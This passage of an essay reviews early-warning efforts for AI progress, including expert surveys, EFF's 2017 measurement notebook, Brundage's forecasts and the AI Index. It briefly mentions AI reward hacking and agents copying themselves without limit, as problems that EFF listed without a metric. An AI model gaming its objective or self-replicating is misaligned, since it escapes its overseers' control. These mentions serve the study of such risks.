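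The evidence on the overall pace is reasonable, but the evidence on which areas would advance fastest is much weaker. Levermore shuffled the dates only once. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, so the experts beat chance by less than his table suggests. A forecaster with no idea which milestones would come first could have given each one a 28% chance. That forecaster would also have expected nine successes and would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's rounding doesn't explain this, since reading each forecast off a straight line between the dates also gives about 0.22.

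Six of the 32 milestones account for 4.86 of the experts' total penalty of 6.80: writing Python, transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no definite answer, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and generating video of a scene from a new angle. By Levermore's calculation, the experts had given each only a 10% chance, and AI did all six. AI missed four milestones to which they had given at least a 50% chance, all involving games or laundry. Levermore also noticed this pattern. The errors in each direction roughly cancelled, so the experts were about right on the total number of milestones met, although they had misjudged where the progress would be.

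### The milestones in late 2026

The gap has widened since then. For each milestone, the next table gives the year by which the median respondent, among those who answered in years, saw a 50% chance of reaching it, and the nearest achievement.

| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals in July 2019 |
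| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not yet in 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, given a video of the screen | 2021 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in October 2019, but did not work from video |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Late 2021 | Not yet in 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022, though judges disagree |
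| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | OpenAI's Codex, July 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, though people had posed them |

Milestones in games and household chores came late or remained doubtful, and the experts were most wrong about mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, about 25 years before the date by which the experts gave AI a 50% chance of success. Applying Levermore's method to the Putnam forecast today would give a penalty of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

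According to the writer Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. This mostly meets the theorem milestone, but the 2016 wording also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and these problems came from people. Researchers had expected the part that AI achieved to take half a century, but it took ten years.

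The respondents who answered in probabilities gave the Putnam and theorem milestones a 5% chance each of being reached within ten years. A reader who planned around the 50% dates would have seen no hurry, but one who took the 5% seriously would at least have watched mathematics.

The survey's 50% date for AI playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a human novice after ten minutes was 2026. General-purpose models have made slow progress on this. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an essay in which a forecaster scored predictions for the year, set a much easier target. The forecaster had given AI without special training about an 80% chance of playing *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026.

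### Later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, based on replies from 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The table gives the years in which the averaged forecasts reached 50%.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
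| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, when the first large language models appeared, the HLMI date barely moved and the date for full automation moved 26 years later. In the 14 months between the second and third surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the dates came forward by 13 and 48 years respectively. The 2023 survey drew on four more venues than the earlier ones, so some of the shift might come from a different group of respondents. But if researchers did change their minds, they did so after the public had seen the same evidence, so on this record expert opinion lags behind progress in language models.

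In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, but each respondent gave three points, so the fitted curve often missed one of them. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

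Other choices affected the result more. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which he considered two wordings of one question, and took the median forecast instead of the mean. With this method, the typical expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published averages for HLMI alone had put the 20% date at 2031. Choices made after all the responses were in therefore moved the 20% date by 17 years, and a plan that depended on it would have had that much more or less time.

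Adamczewski also measured how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

In October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* responded to critics who had dismissed the surveys as small or skewed towards people who worry about AI. About 15% of those invited had replied in 2023, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia replied less often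 than average and expected AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

Grace called the forecasts rough estimates and suggested that the right response is usually to study the problem more carefully, and urgently. In her view, their main value is as evidence that many AI researchers see a serious risk, when people had often assumed that none did. That is a reason to investigate even if the forecast dates are wrong. Grace reports that the first paper on the survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

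### How recent forecasts have done

Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers said in the December 2024 survey when they expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the calibre of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. If so, the solution came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median answer.

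Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he estimated that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. His own forecasts, though bolder than most, were also too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

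He attributes his misses partly to the speed-up that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread benchmark curves by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a two-point gain, although on a steady exponential trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions for the end of 2025 and found most of them close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. Short-range forecasts of well-known benchmarks can evidently be accurate, but this set failed on hacking, the skill a security agency would most want early warning about.

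Experts do not always lead other forecasters, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. Participants forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. According to Todd, a model had reached three hours by the end of April. The experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters, who had been the slowest group in Todd's comparison, expected them by 2028.

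### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that neither expert opinion nor visible progress would ever get people to agree that it was time to act. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay alongside two new AI Impacts posts about the survey.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, even when they suspect a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone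 know that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so they can leave without embarrassment.

He then argued that nothing would do this job for AGI:

- Experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one.
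- The people with the most advanced knowledge determine when a breakthrough comes. Everyone else judges by what they themselves know how to do.
- Researchers judge the difficulty of a task by their present tools, and the tools improve quickly.
- Each impressive result can be explained away. When a computer won at chess, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought.

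Yudkowsky cited the gap between the two averaged dates in Grace's survey, 44 and 121 years by his count, as an example of what happens when people have to estimate something they cannot estimate. A reader of his essay suggested a milder explanation, which another reader confirmed from the survey's design. Respondents in the group with the later date first gave dates for four occupations, then for one they expected to be automated especially late, and only then for all occupations. Because they had already put the hardest job far in the future, they had to put full automation later still. The gap may therefore not show that the answers were meaningless, but it does show that a few preliminary questions can move researchers' estimates by decades, which is a serious flaw in a source of early warning.

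In his essay, Yudkowsky describes asking a conference panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. The 2016 respondents in effect answered a ten-year version of the question. The three milestones they thought least likely within a decade were writing a best-selling novel (1%), proving publishable theorems (5%) and matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (5%). AI matched the best Putnam entrants within the decade, and had solved hundreds of open problems a few months after the decade ended. Yudkowsky had called the two-year problem hard and the ten-year problem "laughably hard", and the survey results support him on the ten-year problem.

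The survey gives less support to Yudkowsky's view that experts' forecasts contain almost no information. The experts predicted roughly the right number of milestones over five and a half years, and the forecasts that Epoch AI scored were mostly good a year ahead. One reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, made the related objection that the absence of any sign of a breakthrough is at least weak evidence that none is close. Expert opinion also moved a long way towards earlier dates in 2023. But it did not converge, as Adamczewski's range from 1% to 60% shows, and Yudkowsky's alarm requires experts to agree.

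In 2020, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, argued that certain advances would act like canaries in a coal mine, and that ample time would remain after they appeared. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that this plan fails if the interval between the canaries and AGI is short, in which case people should start worrying much sooner. Intervals between milestones can be short, as mathematics shows. The experts surveyed in 2016 expected 15 years between the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, but the gap was less than one year.

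Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, a somewhat arbitrary milestone might work as an alarm, provided that people had rehearsed what to do when AI reached it. Yudkowsky said that anyone who seriously intended to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when. Grace's team described its milestones in some detail and gave dates for them, but nobody had attached an action to any of them.

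People can disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone, even one written down in advance. Levermore decided in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high grades. Asterisk's essay, published the same year, says that AI had started writing high-school essays in 2022. The Python milestone allowed the machine only a definition of sorting and some examples, while Codex had learned from large amounts of public code, which includes many sorting programs. Anyone who wanted such milestones to trigger a response would have to settle beforehand who decides whether AI has reached one.

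## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's AI Progress Measurement project, 2017

In 2017 Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of EFF gathered published test results from across the field to assess which of dozens of tasks AI could already do. They plotted the results in one public document, marked the tests they considered solved, and listed abilities for which they had no test.

### Why EFF started it

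The project grew out of worries about security. In May 2016 Eckersley, then EFF's chief computer scientist, and his colleague Jeremy Gillula spoke to the Open Philanthropy Project, which wanted to fund policy work on the long-term effects of AI. The notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), record Eckersley's fear that an aggressive AI program, once shared openly, could copy itself rapidly and come to dominate. EFF also worried that criminals might make malware from a successful entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between computer programs that the US defence research agency DARPA was about to hold.

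Gillula expected AI to advance through a steady stream of software releases, and thought the significant moments might be hard to notice. He still thought that important technical developments would probably give one or two years' notice. According to the same notes, an AI company would need about ten years to build defences that could stop expert thieves from stealing its programs. If both figures are right, a company that waits for the warning would start about eight or nine years too late.

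In November 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded EFF $199,000 for preliminary work, led by Eckersley, on policy questions about progress in AI (*Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*, 2016). EFF launched the pilot in June 2017. Eckersley wrote on the technology site Slashdot that EFF had decided to find out the ratio of hype to real progress (*EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*).

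In its launch post, EFF said it wanted to know "what types of AI we need to start engaging with" in law, politics and technical safety. It added that journalists, policymakers and technology users must be able to anticipate risks and policy questions "before they arise".

EFF's project came closer than any other in this group to stating a warning purpose. EFF named the people who should be informed, and it named itself as one of the organisations that would respond, since it regularly sues and lobbies. But it never chose a test score that would trigger a response, or said what that response would be. In the project's FAQ, Eckersley and Nasser wrote that they did not know when AGI would arrive, and that the project was not meant to answer that question.

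### Problems, metrics and measurements

The project produced *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a Jupyter notebook, which is a web document that combines text with the code that draws its charts. The notebook is organised into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is an important kind of task, such as recognising what is in a picture. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a benchmark such as ImageNet. A measurement is one program's score on one metric at one date, such as AlexNet's error of 16.4% in October 2012. A problem can have several metrics or none, and it can contain smaller problems.

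Ideally, each metric would specify the training data as well as the task, because a task gets easier with more examples to learn from. On one set of simple reading questions in the notebook, programs that trained on 10,000 examples of each kind of question got up to 99.7% right. The EFF marked this metric solved and the version with 1,000 examples unsolved.

The project team also tagged the problems. The tag "agi" means that most capable people can solve the problem, so an AGI could too. "Super" means that only the very best people, or whole organisations, can solve it, and "verysuper" means that nobody can yet. The team called comparison with humans a very arbitrary standard, though a familiar one. Other tags give the subject, such as vision or language. "Safety" covers problems whose solution would make AI safer, and "unsafe" covers abilities that might do harm.

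The fuller of the project's two 2017 versions contains 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements. EFF marked 62 of the metrics as solved. The 27 problems tagged "agi" had 112 metrics, and EFF marked 57 of these metrics as solved but only two of the problems. Programs had passed about half of the tests for human-level abilities, but in EFF's view they had few of the abilities.

### What the charts recorded

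The table shows some of the series. The scores come from the tables in the earlier version, and the last column gives the authors' verdict in the fuller one. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches translations by professionals, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Measure | Early result | Best result listed | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Top-5 error | 28.2% (2010) | 2.25% (2017) | Yes |
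| Transcribing phone calls (Switchboard) | Words wrong | 16.1% (2011) | 5.5% (2017) | Yes |
| Transcribing noisy recordings (CHiME) | Words wrong | 67.9% (2014) | 21.8% (2015) | No verdict |
| Translating English into French | BLEU | 37.0 (2014) | 41.3 (2017) | No |
| Translating English into German | BLEU | 20.7 (2014) | 26.4 (2017) | No |
| Answering questions on a text (SQuAD) | Exact answers | 71.6% (2016) | 77.7% (2017) | No |
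| Predicting English text (Hutter Prize) | Bits per character | 1.6 (2011) | 1.31 (2016) | Yes |

The last row is a form of perplexity, measured on letters instead of words. A score of 1.6 bits per character is equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely characters, since 2 to the power of 1.6 is about 3. A score of 1.31 bits is equivalent to choosing among about two and a half. Eckersley and Nasser quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people need between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. They marked the metric unsolved in the earlier version and solved in the later one, so by their reckoning machines had just reached the weak end of the human range. Developers later built general language models by training them to predict text, the same task this metric measures, but the notebook did not distinguish this chart from a hundred others.

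The EFF also tracked perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, without judging whether the task was solved. In another language task, LAMBADA, a program has to supply the last word of a passage, which can be guessed only from the wider context. In one example, a character explains how to click the shutter, and the missing word is "camera". For code generation, the EFF used card2code, in which a program reads the text of a trading card from a game such as *Hearthstone* and writes the code for it. The EFF called this kind of programming a very unsolved problem and marked both LAMBADA and the card tests as unsolved.

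Of the notebook's 134 metrics, 58 were for Atari 2600 games, including *Pitfall!* twice under different spellings. Atari games also accounted for 46 of the 62 solved metrics. An index of AI progress based on the share of solved metrics would therefore have mostly measured progress on Atari games.

The notebook's contents depended on which results researchers had published and who volunteered. For example, it has a chart for picking out instrumental tracks in a music collection, and Yann Bayle, whose research the chart cites, contributed to the notebook. The entries also contained mistakes. In the earlier version, Eckersley and Nasser gave ImageNet's best error for 2014 as 7.4%, the score of a network called VGG, although GoogLeNet had won that year with 6.66%. They also left out a February 2015 result of 4.94%, which beat the human baseline. They admitted that, for roughly the first hundred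 entries, they had not carefully checked which revision of a paper first reported the score, so some dates may be wrong.

The charts also had no common scale. One counted wrong words, another BLEU points and a third bits per character, so a reader could not tell whether the field as a whole was speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI researchers with funding from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one framework, without assuming in advance how abilities grow over time. The paper uses the framework to forecast AI's abilities and finds that it can detect rapid accelerations.

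### The entries without data

By EFF's count, 34 of the 58 problems had no metric. Ten of these were only headings, such as "Vision", with metrics further down. The remaining 24 had nothing to measure them at any level, which is as many as the problems that did have metrics. They included these:

- learning something important from a single example, which researchers call one-shot learning;
- finding security bugs in software;
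- preventing an autonomous AI agent from copying itself without limit;
- avoiding "reward hacking", in which a program finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

A related entry listed a metric for a single system that could solve every other solved problem in the notebook, but nobody had a score for it.

Bug-finding was the only problem with the "unsafe" tag. The authors also tagged it "safety", because they were unsure whether machines that find bugs would make the world safer or less safe. Of the eleven problems tagged "safety", ten had no metric. The other, detecting pedestrians for self-driving cars, had five metrics, but the authors had not yet entered any scores. The notebook therefore contained no data on the dangers of AI. The entries for the two dangers that EFF had raised with its funder in 2016, automated hacking and self-copying, were both blank.

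A blank entry, meaning a problem with no metric, is still useful for warning. An ordinary list of benchmark results includes only tasks that somebody has turned into a test, so a reader may take the absence of an untested danger as a sign of safety. Eckersley and Nasser listed the problems first and then looked for metrics, so their readers could see which problems still needed a test and that steady charts gave no reassurance about them. The first benchmark for a blank entry would also have been informative, since researchers rarely build one for a task they consider hopeless.

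Hacking shows how such a gap can hinder forecasting. In 2017, forecasters had no series of hacking results to extrapolate. Researchers later built tests of hacking, including Cybench, but even with these tests, the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored missed the Cybench result by a wide margin.

The blanks were ambiguous, however, because EFF's label for them was "either not in this notebook, or none in the open literature". For example, researchers had published plenty of pedestrian-detection results that EFF had not yet imported. A blank can serve as a warning only if somebody keeps checking whether it is still blank, and why.

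### What the data could forecast

A chart can give early warning only if people can predict roughly where its next points will fall. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tried to make such predictions for Atari games. He and Jack Clark had compiled one of the collections that EFF merged into its notebook. Researchers put Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, then take a program's median score across several dozen games. In April 2016, Brundage fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the best medians so far. In May he predicted a best median of 190–250% by the end of the year, and two new papers reported medians near the bottom and top of this range.

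In January 2017 Brundage published forecasts for the year. He argued that such forecasts, extended to robot control, could improve "our early warning system for economic impacts of AI". A year later he scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). The last column of the table shows each forecast's contribution to the Brier score, the measure Levermore used for the 2016 survey, where 0 is perfect.

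| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.00 |
| Superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard Atari game | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Superhuman play at Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
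| Impressive advance in transferring skills between tasks | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| A top-three *StarCraft* program uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Programs learn Atari from far less data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

Brundage gave his Brier score as 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. That includes a twelfth forecast, a subsidiary one he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. He noticed that he had done best where he could extrapolate numbers and worst where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. His figures support this, since the three Atari forecasts he read off a trend line average 0.12, while the other eight average 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

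The good result for Atari depended on Ape-X, a program that used far more computing power than earlier ones. It scored 434%, which made the median forecasts come true. The best comparable result without the extra computing was 223%, from Rainbow. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari research who helped with the scoring, thought that all three trend forecasts would have failed if only results with equal amounts of computing counted. In that case, their average score worsens from 0.12 to 0.45, and Brundage's overall score becomes 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%.

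The larger number is arguably the right one for early warning, since the harm a system can do depends on its abilities, whatever they cost. But a forecaster also needs to know how much of a rise came from extra computing and how long developers can keep paying for more. EFF's notebook could not help with this because it did not track the speed or efficiency of training, though Eckersley and Nasser wrote in their list of questions that they would have loved to.

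Each of Brundage's wrong forecasts overestimated progress. Some had no upper limit, so they could not have underestimated it. He also preferred to overestimate, because he thought underestimating progress was riskier and because most sensible responses, such as more safety research or a better social safety net, do good even if progress is slow. This is a reasonable case for tolerating false alarms when the response is cheap, but a much weaker one for expensive measures such as halting a product.

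The notebook could also have helped to settle one of these forecasts. Brundage had defined speech recognition as essentially solved if machines beat people on seven of ten recognised benchmarks. EFF listed ten speech metrics and marked five as solved, but gave no verdict on the other five. Brundage scored the forecast as false, noting that background noise, accents and several people talking at once still made speech recognition difficult. He wanted others to use the data from EFF and the AI Index to work out how predictable AI progress is.

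### Would regulators use it?

Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor who had published a roadmap of AI policy issues, doubted that officials needed detailed measurements of AI progress. "I'm not sure how useful it'll be," he told Tom Simonite in the 2017 WIRED article *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?* He thought decision-makers had more need of a general understanding of the technology and a strong sense of values.

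Eckersley replied that the uses would become clear with time. In Futurism's *Keeping Tabs on AI*, he gave the example of the debate over whether automation takes people's jobs, which tracking could inform with real data. He added that the data already supported the idea that AI safety and security was a relevant and "perhaps even urgent" field of research.

Neither of Eckersley's examples is convincing. The notebook did not measure employment, and nobody can turn a BLEU score into a number of translators out of work without a great deal of other evidence. It had no safety measurements either, so any case for urgency on safety had to rest on fast progress in other areas and on the lack of safety measurements. The notebook also gave Calo some support. It says that many of AI's interesting privacy problems will come from choices about how to apply it, not from a lack of progress in algorithms,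 and a privacy regulator could not have learned from any benchmark what to do about those choices.

But Calo's argument works better for deciding what the rules should be than when they are needed. It also fitted his view of the technology, since someone who expects slow progress has little reason to measure it. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) quotes an essay in which he wrote that nothing in the literature suggested AI could fully model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal". If abilities can arrive decades before experts expect them, as they did in mathematics, officials who understand the technology only in general terms will learn about a change after it has happened.

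CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later took a position between the two, suggesting that governments continuously monitor both publication patterns and technical benchmarks to detect significant advances. Its researchers tested the method on re-identification (recognising the same person in different images), speaker recognition and image synthesis. Governments have more obvious reasons to care about these three than about most Atari games.

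### How the updating stopped

Eckersley and Nasser hoped that a coalition of organisations would support the notebook and that volunteers would maintain it. Anyone could edit the data on the code-sharing site GitHub. "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" they told people who asked why a data set was missing. The number of measurements rose from 1,636 to 1,702 between the two versions from 2017, but the project did not become self-sustaining. A notice at the top now describes it as active during 2017 and not updated since. Updates ended before the first large language models appeared, so the entry for a single system that solves many problems was still blank when it became interesting.

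Papers with Code, a website that collected AI research papers with their software and results, imported EFF's data. Its public tool for gathering best results, *sota extractor*, includes a program that converts the data into the site's own format. That format has fields for a task's name, description, subtasks and data sets, but none for tags. Anyone who got EFF's results this way would have lost the tags "agi", "safety" and "unsafe", the part of the project most relevant to early warning.

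Papers with Code grew far larger than the EFF's notebook, with more than 1,500 leaderboards covering over 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera. It shut down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), from a site that hopes to replace it, reports that Meta, which owned Papers with Code, retired it and that the web address now leads to a list of trending papers at the AI company Hugging Face. An archive of the old data survives, but nobody maintains the leaderboards. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the site, using AI agents to read papers and compile leaderboards and verifying the results himself. AI may solve the labour shortage that the EFF authors complained of, but the site would still depend on the goodwill of one person or company, which is a poor foundation for a warning system that may have to run for decades before it is needed.

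### A small circle

The people behind these projects knew one another and used the same data. Open Philanthropy, which paid for EFF's work, also gave AI Impacts $32,000 (Open Philanthropy, *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, 2017). The notebook's acknowledgements include Helen Toner, who took part in the 2016 conversation for Open Philanthropy, and Katja Grace, whose *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* was one of the sources EFF merged. Owain Evans, a co-author of Grace's survey of researchers, contributed to the notebook. The Swedish chess ratings appear in Grace's 2013 paper, AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps and EFF's charts.

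In the acknowledgements, Eckersley and Nasser also thank Brundage and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's study of training compute the following year. Jack Clark helped set up the AI Index. Eckersley and Nasser also mention productive discussions with people at OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Building on earlier projects saved work, but it also means that the projects do not confirm one another. Where several of them report the same steady rise in chess, they are using the same set of ratings. All of them also relied on published results, so they would have missed any advance that a company kept to itself.

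## The AI Index from 2017

In late 2017 a group led from Stanford University published the first AI Index, a collection of statistics about the field, using data from EFF and other sources. The AI Index is larger than EFF's project and has lasted much longer, reaching its ninth edition in 2026.

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary had endowed at Stanford three years earlier. AI100's first report, in 2016, tried to anticipate how AI would affect city life by 2030. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* reported that Russ Altman, AI100's faculty director, said the study needed to collect data more continuously between reviews. AI100 therefore provided the first money for the Index. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford,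 had the idea and formed a steering committee with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao also helped pay for the first edition.

Shoham told Stanford News that people discussing AI were in many ways "flying blind" because they lacked data, and that he wanted to give them a "fact-based measuring stick". In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that AI researchers had a duty to explain their field clearly to outsiders. He asked whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, or destroy jobs, worsen bias and concentrate knowledge and wealth unfairly. Opinions differed, and the Index was meant to give the debate a factual basis. Most of the changes he named would take years to show, so regularly published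 statistics suit them fairly well.

### A statistic or an alarm

Stanford News compared the Index with gross domestic product (GDP) and the S&P 500 share index, which track the American economy and stock market. Statisticians publish GDP on a fixed calendar and try to make each figure comparable with the last, even if they have to wait for better data. An alarm has to be fast, so for a town at risk of flooding, a rough river reading now is more useful than an exact one tomorrow.

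GDP helps to warn people because institutions watch it alongside other figures and have the job of reacting. A central bank, for example, can cut interest rates when the economy weakens. Since GDP describes a quarter that is already over, central bankers also watch figures that change sooner, such as new factory orders.

The AI Index could be published regularly, as GDP is, but it had no common unit for adding up its figures. GDP adds up cars and haircuts in dollars, while the Index had at least 18 separate series, including papers, students, job openings and error rates. There was also no equivalent of a central bank for AI, with a duty to read the figures and the power to respond.

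### The 2017 report and its Vibrancy Index

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now publishes the AI Index. Its official page for the first edition, *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), divides the main data into two kinds. "Volume of activity" includes conference attendance and investment in start-ups. "Technical performance" covers how well systems do tasks such as understanding images and proving theorems.

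The index recorded steep growth in AI activity. Stanford News reported that the number of active AI start-ups had grown 14-fold since 2000 and venture capital investment had grown sixfold. The number of AI papers published each year had grown ninefold in 20 years, and enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine-learning course had grown 45-fold in 30 years.

Shoham's team also combined three of these series in an experimental measure, the AI Vibrancy Index, meant to show how lively the field was. They divided each year's papers, course enrolment and venture capital by the level of the same series in 2000, so that every series started at 1, and then averaged the three:

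Vibrancy = (papers ÷ papers in 2000 + enrolment ÷ enrolment in 2000 + investment ÷ investment in 2000) ÷ 3

In 2018 the team moved the starting year to 2010. The starting year can change the result a great deal, as in these invented figures, where investment was high in 2000, during the dot-com boom, and then fell.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Students enrolled | 100 | 200 | 800 |
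| Venture capital | $400m | $100m | $1,600m |
| Vibrancy, starting from 2000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Vibrancy, starting from 2010 | – | 1.0 | 7.3 |

Between 2010 and 2017, vibrancy grew almost fourfold on the first scale and more than sevenfold on the second, using the same data. Investment makes up a quarter of the 2017 total on the first scale and nearly three-quarters on the second. If investors then halved their spending, vibrancy would fall by about 13% on the first scale and 36% on the second, even if no AI system had become worse.

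Similarly, in the real data, venture capital largely drove the Vibrancy Index because it had grown the most, according to *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018). The report invited readers to download the data and choose their own weights. It also noted that the 2017 enrolment figures had come from Stanford alone, so a third of the first Vibrancy Index depended on enrolment in a few courses at one university.

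A combined measure like this is a poor warning indicator. It would have risen in a speculative bubble and fallen in a crash. It also contained no technical results, so a laboratory could have made a dangerous breakthrough without changing any of the three series.

The 2017 report also listed a few cases in which AI had reached or approached human performance, including chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go and the classification of skin cancers from photographs. According to the official page, the report discussed how hard such comparisons are. Grace's survey had given dates for milestones that AI had yet to reach, but the Index's list covered only past results, so it gave readers no future milestones to watch for.

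The report's makers acknowledged several limitations. It tracked technical areas in which AI was already advancing, so its charts were bound to show progress. Shoham called it very centred on the United States. Its investment data covered venture capital but not research spending by governments and established companies, although much of the most advanced work was going on inside companies such as Google. The data therefore left out spending at the laboratories most likely to produce a surprise.

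None of the measures counted harms or tested AI for dangerous abilities. To interpret the numbers, the report included an Expert Forum, where AI researchers commented in their own words. Experts could raise dangers there, but their comments did not provide data that later reports could update each year.

### How one reader took it

In December 2017 a Bloomberg columnist concluded from the report that AI was much less important than people thought. The column, reprinted in Business Standard as *Artificial intelligence still isn't a game changer*, acknowledged the growth in the data. Researchers had published 18,664 AI papers in 2016, investors were backing 743 AI firms, and machines had matched people at transcribing telephone conversations. But the columnist thought the report's "most surprising revelation" was that researchers were hardly closer to replicating human intelligence than they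 had been decades earlier.

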